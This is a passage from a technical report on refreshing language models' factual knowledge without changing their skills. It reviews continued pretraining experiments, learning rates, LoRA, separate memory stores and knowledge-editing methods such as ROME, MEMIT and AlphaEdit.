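Öncel and colleagues checked this with an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out a change larger than a set margin, here 0.01 in either direction. An ordinary significance test, which looks for a difference from zero, can miss one simply because there is too little data. The 90% confidence interval for the mean change ran from −0.001 to +0.007, inside the margin. This is good evidence that the average hardly moved, and that it was more likely to have risen slightly than fallen. It is weaker evidence about any one model or skill.

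Scores on individual tasks changed more. According to Öncel and colleagues, all six models improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, although two models' scores are unchanged to two decimal places. OLMo2-1B gained the most, 0.04. These gains aren't surprising, because the filter had selected educational pages. The choice of pages alone can slightly improve a skill, even if the update is described as factual and every page is newer than the cutoff.

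On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, OLMo2-7B fell from 0.64 to 0.58 and OLMo2-1B from 0.57 to 0.50. Öncel and colleagues suggest that this was a trade-off for learning more about the news, since the OLMo2 models were among those that gained most. Gemma also gained a lot without losing anything on this task, but its score of 0.24 had little room to fall, since guessing among five options gives 0.20.

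OLMo2-7B is the clearest example of how an average can hide changes on individual tasks. Its overall average stayed at 0.73, but its arithmetic score fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Öncel and colleagues write that eleven of the thirteen tasks stayed within 0.02 for all models, but their full results show larger changes on BoolQ and arithmetic as well as on the two exceptions they name. A rule based only on the average would have missed the drop in arithmetic, and could miss a gain of the same size.

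The overall pattern held in another model family. Öncel and colleagues updated three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, using an assumed cutoff. All three improved by 0.03 to 0.05 on questions from after that cutoff, and their general averages changed by at most 0.005.

### Learning rates and low-rank updates

If facts and general ability responded to different training settings, a developer could choose settings that added only facts. Öncel and colleagues looked for such settings by updating Gemma-3-1B at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. The table shows some of the results, with news questions scored by Macro-F1 and everything else by accuracy. SciQ and ARC-Easy are science tests.

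| Learning rate | News questions | General average | SciQ | BoolQ | ARC-Easy | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 0.00003 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.0003 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The news score peaked at a learning rate near 0.00003. At 0.0003 it was below its starting point, while the general average was still rising. Öncel and colleagues think that large changes to the weights disrupt precise memories, such as who did what and when, more easily than they disrupt reasoning, which is spread more widely through the model. If they are right, a low learning rate would add facts without changing skills, and capping the rate might be an easy way to limit a refresh to facts.

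The details don't support this very well. SciQ, BoolQ and ARC-Easy account for the entire rise in the general average at the highest rate, while scores on the other ten tasks fell slightly overall. The starting scores on those three tasks were also suspiciously low. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same base model 63.2% on BoolQ and 73.0% on ARC-Easy, compared with 38% and 46% here. The two evaluations may have presented the questions differently, but the model clearly had more ability than Öncel and colleagues' tests brought out. The high learning rate probably made it better at answering in the form the tests expected. On BoolQ, the training may only have switched the model from answering no to answering yes. About 62% of the correct answers are yes, so always answering no would score 38% and always answering yes would score 62%.

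The best learning rate also differed between models. OLMo2-1B did best on the news at 0.000001, a rate that barely changed Gemma. At 0.0000263, OLMo2-1B scored slightly worse than before the update. In work on Active Reading, Lin, Berges and colleagues needed a rate of 0.0003 to teach Llama-3.1-8B facts from a large set of articles. This at first damaged what the model already knew, but adding more ordinary pretraining text repaired the damage and also improved recall of the new facts. Any fixed cap on the rate would therefore suit some models and some kinds of text much better than others. Gemma did improve on the news at moderate rates with little change in its other scores, but this doesn't show that the learning rate can separate facts from skills.

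Another way to keep an update narrow might be to limit how many numbers it can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, so training adjusts about 1 million numbers. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 on after-cutoff questions before its update and 0.540 after a full update. With LoRA, it scored 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. LoRA was no faster than full training, but it used less memory. It also keeps the original weights, so the developer can remove the update later.

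That would help an inspector who wanted to compare a model with and without its refresh. But a low-rank update can evidently change skills as well as facts. In one LoRA run, Gemma's arithmetic score fell from 0.55 to 0.42, further than in any of the full updates. So limiting the number of adjustable weights, at least at these ranks, would not guarantee that an update left skills unchanged.

### Why other updates did more damage

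Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of serious forgetting to the many recrawled pages in the new text, which acted as replay. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training only on pages that had not been crawled before.

The breadth of the new text may also have limited forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the weights that turn a model's internal state into a score for each possible token. The tokens affected were those that rarely appeared in the new text. An adjustment to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in every configuration that trained stably. Broad English web text uses most of the English vocabulary, so it would cause less of this forgetting than a narrow collection.

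Training on updated versions of old pages is not enough by itself to update a model's knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) used LoRA to train three models for ten passes over the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places. The old versions had been in the training data of one model, OLMo-7B, and probably of the two Llama models too. OLMo's recall of facts rose to at most 49% by the second pass and then declined. Scores on unrelated tests of social reasoning and academic subjects began to fall during the first pass. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs prevented this decline, but the model then learned almost nothing.

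Longer training made the results worse. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on just the 100 main articles, its recall peaked at 37–38% within five passes, then fell to 20–23%. Its score on the unrelated tests dropped from 50% to below 30% within ten passes. Putting the relevant articles in the prompt worked better than any of the updates.

Teaching facts one at a time can do even more damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA. Their method, which changes only a few entries in a special memory layer, limited the drop to 11%.

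Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, added up to 3,000 facts to the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model learned nearly all of them in most settings. But in almost every setting, its reliability fell on more facts than it rose on. Its scores on outside tests also declined.

The quality of the text also matters. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained Llama-3-8B on about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter posts and then post-trained it. Before this training, the model scored 77.2% on ARC-Challenge when allowed to reason step by step. It scored 72.1% after training on long posts that nobody had liked or shared, and 57.2% after training on short, popular ones. The model had begun to skip steps in its reasoning. Social media would be a tempting source for a refresh because news often appears there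 first.

Some narrower updates have done little harm. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), models trained further on German medical text showed no catastrophic forgetting on German versions of general tests, including the mathematics test GSM8K, and in several cases improved slightly. By contrast, Atreya and colleagues saw GSM8K scores collapse after updating a post-trained Llama model. Harmon and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions given extensive further pretraining on programming or mathematics. They found low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models, and few gains outside the target subject.

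The safest updates in this group used a lot of varied text, and the worst repeated a small amount of text many times. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that variety is the cause, but that explanation fits what Han and colleagues found about rare tokens. The pattern also complicates an exemption, because a rule that allowed only a short list of verified facts would be easy to inspect but could push developers towards the most damaging kind of update. A few billion tokens of ordinary web pages would be safer for the model but much harder to check for material that teaches skills.

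### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest of the six models has 8 billion weights, and Öncel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results hold for the most capable models. Larger models might forget less, as Harmon and colleagues found, but they might also learn more from the same text. A page explaining a new mathematical method is of little use to a model that struggles with arithmetic, but a stronger model might learn to apply the method.

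The tests could also have missed changes in the small models. Before its update, Gemma scored 0.26 on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, where guessing would score 0.25. It had almost no measurable ability to lose, and a small improvement would have left its score close to chance.

None of the thirteen tasks involves writing a long program or working as an agent, which means carrying out a series of actions with software tools. These abilities matter most to proposals to stop AI from improving itself, and small changes in accuracy add up over many steps. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will finish the task 37% of the time. If an update lowered the success rate per step to 98.5%, the model would finish only 22% of the time. A drop or gain of half a percentage point would fall well within the margin that Öncel and colleagues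 used, so either would be easy to miss.

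## Where facts and skills sit in the weights

Öncel and colleagues could not confine an update to facts by lowering the learning rate or using low-rank matrices. Both techniques limit how the weights can change, regardless of what those weights do. To target facts, researchers would need to identify the weights that store them, and the update would spare skills only if skills depend on other weights.

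### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers then process each token's vector separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues argued that the feed-forward layers work as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, a layer turns the input vector x into the output

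y = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

The keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are weights. The product x·kᵢ is large when the input resembles the key, and in simple versions f turns negative numbers into zero, so only matching keys contribute. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. For example, a key that responds to "the capital of France is" might have a value that makes "Paris" more likely. A layer typically has four times as many keys as there are numbers in the input vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

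The number of facts is far larger, so they have to share weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) gives a way to see what sharing does, by expressing a trained layer as a function of its training examples. Each training step adds a product of two vectors to a weight matrix W:

W_new = W + d kᵀ

Here k is the input at that step, and d is the change that the step makes to the output when k has length 1. For a different input k′, the step changes the output by d(k·k′), which is zero only if the two inputs are at right angles.

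*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes an idealised matrix that stores many associations and still returns the right one, because the keys are nearly at right angles to each other. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, so one new fact would barely affect an unrelated answer. After 10,000 new facts, the random shifts in that answer would add up to about √(10,000/4,096), or 1.6, times the change that storing one fact makes to its own answer. Replay helps because training can then correct these shifts.

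The vectors for related facts overlap much more than those for random ones. Two questions about the same footballer produce similar vectors, so updating the model's answer about his club could disturb its answer about his nationality. But a developer wouldn't want to remove all overlap, because it also lets a model recognise a reworded question.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) proves, within its mathematical framework, that factual knowledge breaks down into frequency information stored at the level of tokens. If real models work this way, how much a new fact damages old ones should depend partly on which tokens they share. Han and colleagues found that forgetting was concentrated in tokens that were rare in the new text, which also suggests token-level storage.

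### Removing the weights behind recitation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, removed some of a model's weights to test whether recall and reasoning depend on different ones. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A passage that the model has memorised word for word tends to have high curvature in a few directions, but those directions differ from one passage to the next, so their curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that the model uses for many kinds of text still have high curvature on average.

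Merullo and colleagues rewrote each chosen weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ gᵢaⱼᵀ

The aⱼ are the main directions of the vectors entering the matrix, and the gᵢ are the main directions of the error signals at its output. The curvature of a component is roughly λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure the strength of gᵢ and aⱼ. They kept the most curved components, enough to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers.

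| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

This is good evidence that recall and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights. The separation is incomplete, since the model kept most of its factual recall and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

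The results for facts also varied widely around the average. Accuracy changed by a few points at most on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on who runs a company, one of the rarest kinds. A refresh would include many facts like that, because chief executives change and few pages mention most of them.

Arithmetic declined even more than factual recall. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU academic test, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised sums or had a precise calculating mechanism that few other tasks use.

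Arithmetic is a skill that seems to depend on the same kind of weights as rare facts. This may help explain why Öncel and colleagues' update made OLMo2-7B worse at arithmetic but better at BoolQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer to each question.

The experiment shows which abilities depend on the flat directions, but not where a model would store new facts during an update. The researchers chose the layers to edit by testing which edits best suppressed recitation, so editing other layers might have given a different split.

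### Which documents the answers depend on

Researchers can also compare facts with skills by tracing both back to the training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) did this for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. It estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations.

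Retraining the model without each document would have been far too expensive, so they used an approximation:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L is the loss on the document, and H is the curvature of the training loss. The formula estimates how the answer's probability would change if the document counted slightly more in training.

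The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for reasoning questions often contained a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included pages that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics.

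A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Documents mostly didn't help across questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the overlap.

This seems to conflict with Merullo and colleagues, who found that arithmetic depends on narrowly used weights. But both findings can be right if working out which steps to take is a general skill and doing a particular sum is a narrower one. The edited model that answered 220, for example, still took the right steps but got the sum wrong.

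Wikipedia and trivia pages had the most influence on factual answers, while mathematics, code, scientific papers and the StackExchange question-and-answer sites had the most influence on reasoning. A developer could therefore teach fewer skills in a refresh by leaving out the sources that most influence reasoning, though a new software library's documentation contains both facts and procedures.

Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that strongly influenced reasoning. They think this unlikely because the influential pages they did find were so relevant. They also ignored post-training and tracked only the feed-forward weights, although some reasoning may happen in the attention layers. The tasks were very simple compared with what current models can do.

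*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract, structured data with little or no factual content, which improved their later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics. So training can build useful skills without adding facts. It is harder to add facts without also building skills, because most text about the world contains explanations and arguments.

### How the order of training affects later updates

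How a model stores a fact also depends on how it learned that fact. *Specialists Learn Faster* tested this with invented biographies of at least 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models with 110 to 682 million weights trained on each person's records either in date order or shuffled. The date-order models later needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact than the shuffled ones.

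The number of steps N roughly follows the formula

N = D / (ηA‖g₀‖₁)

D is the gap in log-probability between the old answer and the new one, η is the learning rate, and A is a constant fitted to the data. ‖g₀‖₁ is the total size of the gradient at the start of the update, where the gradient determines how each weight should change. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the observed numbers of steps. The date-ordered models learned faster mainly because their initial gradients were 1.2 to 2.8 times as large. They did not usually start much closer to the new answer.

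The order of the training records affects whether the model has to learn which answer belongs to which year. In date order, neighbouring records of a person nearly always agree, so the year adds only 0.01 bits of information about the answer. In shuffled order, it adds 0.69 bits. The models trained in date order were easier to update but forgot past facts. Shuffling the old records and keeping only the recent ones in date order gave good results on both updating and remembering past facts.

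The same approach raised Gemma-2-9B-it's score on current facts from 42% to 98%. The extra training used questions about 5,324 facts, such as who coached a football club, in the same format as the test. The 98% therefore probably measures how well the model learned the answers it was trained on.

The order of the records in a refresh can make a model easier or harder to update later. The model needed 1.3 times fewer steps than the original Gemma to learn a changed fact, but a version trained on the same records in shuffled order needed more steps than the original.

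The evidence that the training did not affect skills is weak. Scores on three tests of school science and everyday reasoning fell by at most 1.1 points, but none of the tests covered mathematics or programming. The model's knowledge of other facts declined more. It lost about a quarter of its previously correct answers to similar questions about past years that the extra training did not cover.

### Separate stores for facts

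If ordinary weights mix facts with skills, a developer could design a model that keeps them apart. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which adds a large table of vectors that the model looks up by phrase.

At each token, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula converts each short phrase into positions in the table, and the model fetches the vectors stored there. It then calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

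α = σ(h·k / √d)

Here h is the model's current vector and k is a transformed copy of the information it fetched, both rescaled to a standard size. Each vector has d components, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the fetched information by α before adding it to its own vector, so an entry that doesn't fit the context has little effect. α is highest for names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

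Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared this design with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. They removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer to make room for a table of 5.7 billion weights. Both models had 26.7 billion weights and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion weights, which made it larger overall but did not increase the computation per token.

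| Test | No table | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

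The table also raised reasoning scores, and by more than it raised scores on the two purely factual tests. Cheng, Tian and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing layers for other work. An ordinary model uses several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. With the table, the model's fifth layer most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it. This limits how cleanly facts can be separated from skills, because moving the storage of facts elsewhere can itself make a model more capable.

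When the researchers switched off the table's output in a trained model, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the table, which may have exaggerated the loss of facts. The researchers also expected this to make results on mixed tasks noisy, so they did not report reasoning scores for this experiment.

Engram is already in use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion weights in that model's lookup tables, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. But each table entry corresponds to a phrase, not a statement about the world, so updating the model on who holds an office could require changing many entries as well as weights outside the table. The Engram experiments did not include updating the table with later facts.

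Apple's design organises its store by topic. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups, split each group into 16 more, and so on until they had 65,536 small groups. Groups at each level can have their own blocks of extra weights, and the model fetches the blocks that match a question. The fetched blocks typically add about 10% to the weights in use. During training, a block changes only when the model reads documents from its group, so unrelated text doesn't overwrite the rare facts stored there. Adding the blocks raised the accuracy of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the least frequently mentioned chemical elements.

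When Pouransari and colleagues trained the main model and the blocks together, scores also rose on tests of what they call common knowledge, which cover reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. A model with 410 million weights scored 56.1% with the blocks, while one with the same amount of training but no blocks scored 53.2%. As with Engram, moving facts out of the main model seems to have helped it with other tasks.

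Another experiment came closer to updating knowledge without adding skills. Pouransari and colleagues froze three released models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and trained only the new blocks added to them. Scores on tests of specific knowledge rose by 3.9 points in every model, while common-knowledge scores changed by +0.6, −1.8 and −1.3 points.

The apparent separation, which an exemption would need, depends on how the researchers grouped the tests. Their specific-knowledge group includes two tests of everyday reasoning and ARC-Challenge, which Öncel and colleagues counted as a test of general ability. The researchers did not test mathematics or programming, and they left improvements in reasoning to future work. The blocks were also trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of general web text rather than a list of facts.

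### How firm the boundary is

In ordinary models, the evidence suggests that facts and skills differ only by degree in where they sit in the weights. Even where Merullo and colleagues found a clear contrast between memorised text and other text, both used the same directions. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. An update that changed only the flat directions might protect logical reasoning better than ordinary training does, but arithmetic would still be at risk. Merullo and colleagues did not try training a model this way.

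If a model has a separate store, a developer could update the store and freeze all the other weights, and an inspector could confirm this by comparing the model before and after the update. But the boundary is between sets of weights, so the inspector couldn't assume that the new contents were only facts. Engram's table can store common fragments of program code as easily as names, and one of Apple's blocks could belong to a group of pages that teach programming.

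## Editing single facts

Most models have no separate store for facts, so an update has to change weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If knowledge editing could change those weights just enough to alter one answer, an update could be a list of facts that a regulator could read in full. The best-known editing methods calculate the necessary weight change directly.

### One edit, step by step

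*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. In one example, they edited a model to place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

The first step in ROME is to choose which layer to edit. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model processed each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times. The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. The third kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its original value, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points.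 Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, so ROME edits one of those.

ROME treats the chosen layer as a key-value memory, so the second step is to compute a key for the subject. ROME puts each of 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that reach the layer's second weight matrix at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k*.

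The third step is to find a value v*, an output vector that makes the model continue with "Paris". An algorithm adjusts this vector without changing the weights. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step changes the weight matrix W so that the key produces the new value:

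W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first bracket is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily other keys use each direction. Dividing by C shifts the change towards directions that few other keys use.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose k* = (1, 1), and other keys use the first direction nine times as heavily as the second, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1), and the formula becomes

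W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(0.1, 0.9)

For the Space Needle's key, 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 1, so the output changes by the full difference and the answer becomes Paris. The output shifts by 10% of the difference for a landmark with the key (1, 0), and by 90% for one with the key (0, 1). An ordinary training step large enough to make the same edit would shift both by 50%. ROME therefore changes the busy directions less than ordinary training would, and the quiet ones more. The quiet directions may still hold knowledge or skills, since Merullo and colleagues found that rare facts and arithmetic depend on narrowly used weights.

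On a standard set of 10,000 facts, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The test applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, whereas a refresh would have to apply all the edits to the same copy.

### Many edits in one model

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one change for a whole batch of facts:

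Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K is the key of a new fact, and each column of R is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C₀ is C multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how ROME and MEMIT are related. Both aim to preserve old associations while storing new ones, but ROME requires the new association to be stored exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors so that it can store a batch at once.

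MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which keeps the change to each one small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order, and each makes up about one-sixth of the difference. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

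*AlphaEdit* (2024) goes further in protecting old knowledge. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix P, which removes the part that would affect stored keys. If the columns of K₀ are those keys, then PK₀ ≈ 0, and

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

In the two-dimensional example, if every stored key lay along (1, 0), the projection would replace (0.1, 0.9) with (0, 1). The edit would still place the Space Needle in Paris, and the stored keys would produce the same outputs as before. Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit has to treat directions they use less than some threshold as empty.

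### How much editing a model can take

Early tests of editing checked the edited facts and a few others, but not whether the model could still perform other tasks. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and question answering. With KN, a method that adjusts individual neurons, a single edit to less than 1% of the weights reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. With ROME, another of the methods, the damage built up over successive edits. Gu and colleagues attributed the damage to overfitting to the edited facts and proposed a remedy, RECT, which keeps only the largest relative changes to the weights.

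In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how many edits it takes to damage a model's general abilities. With most editing methods, Llama-2-7B began to lose abilities before 20 edits, but one method, PMET, did little harm even after hundreds. After 10,000 edits made one at a time, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Editing damaged mathematics, reading and world knowledge about equally. With ROME, larger models declined more slowly than smaller ones.

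The damage accumulates partly because each edit starts from a matrix that earlier edits have distorted. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most to the least it can stretch a vector. A high ratio means a small change can badly disturb the link between a key and its value. With each of three editing methods, the largest stretch grew as edits accumulated while the smallest barely changed, so the 201st edit could do far more harm than the first. Shrinking the largest components of the accumulated change preserved much more of the models' general ability.

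*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. It includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The table gives the model's average percentage score on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The MEND method trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

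| Method | Number of edits | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 53.47 | 28.79 |
| ROME | 10 | 50.73 | 18.69 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RECT | 10 | 45.10 | 20.20 |
| RECT | 100 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 10 | 53.92 | 25.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 53.12 | 24.75 |

Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score about 25%, so the models that scored zero had probably stopped producing usable answers. RECT's drop in mathematics after ten edits may be smaller than reported, possibly because of a copying error. The paper lists the same RECT score, 33.02, for two of the five tests, although the unedited model scored 36.35 on one and 68.67 on the other.

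AlphaEdit left the model's performance in mathematics practically unchanged. After the edits, the model answered eight fewer of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly, but that could easily be chance, and it had scored barely better than guessing before the edits. On the larger MMLU-Pro test, its score fell only from 46.13 to 45.84. So an editing method can leave measured skills largely intact, at least for 100 edits.

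But AlphaEdit was much worse at editing than earlier papers suggested. Many of those papers supplied the correct preceding tokens when scoring each token of an answer, whereas Ren and colleagues made the models write the whole answer. After they edited the full set of facts one at a time, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, and its score on unrelated facts had fallen from 14.3% to 8.4%. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit failed almost completely at sequential edits. MEMIT held up on Llama-3.1 for 500 edits but had collapsed by 1,000. Larger models didn't solve the problem, since ROME also collapsed on Qwen3-14B.

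Ren and colleagues explain the damage by comparing an edit's effect with the normal variation inside the model:

relative change = √n |c| / σ

Here c is the shift that the edit causes along one direction, and σ/√n is the typical size of the model's vectors along it, measured over n inputs. In a direction where the vectors normally vary little, a tiny shift can exceed the whole normal range. After one ROME edit to the reasoning model, the relative change was above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions at most of the layers Ren and colleagues examined. But the figure was the same for AlphaEdit, which preserved the model's mathematical ability, so the measure alone can't explain why one method ruins a model and another doesn't. They describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

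### When reasoning undoes an edit

After a single AlphaEdit edit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 83% of the time, but the reasoning model did so only 43%. Part of the gap may be because the test cut off the reasoning model's output at 1,024 tokens. But Ren and colleagues also found cases in which the model began with the new answer and then abandoned it while reasoning.

In one case, the edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis from Hercules to "Hornax". The model started from Hornax, treated it as the Latin name for Hercules and then as the name of the star, and finally answered Hercules. In another, the edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model considered Dagobert, rejected him, and answered Clovis I, which was neither the original answer nor the edited one.

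These edits were deliberately false, as in most editing research, so rejecting them was partly justified. A real refresh would add true facts, but after a single-fact edit, the rest of the model's knowledge still reflects the old state of the world. A model that checks its answer against that knowledge will find evidence for the old fact even when the new one is true. Ren and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

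### Ten thousand edits without a loss

*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) does report almost no damage from as many as 10,000 simultaneous edits to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B gave the new answer.

| Method | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 78.7% | 38.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 94.0% | 12.1% |
| Latent Knowledge Scalpel | 100.0% | 97.9% |

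Making thousands of edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially reduced the models' scores on school mathematics, logical inference and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. With Latent Knowledge Scalpel, the models kept nearly all of their original ability on all three.

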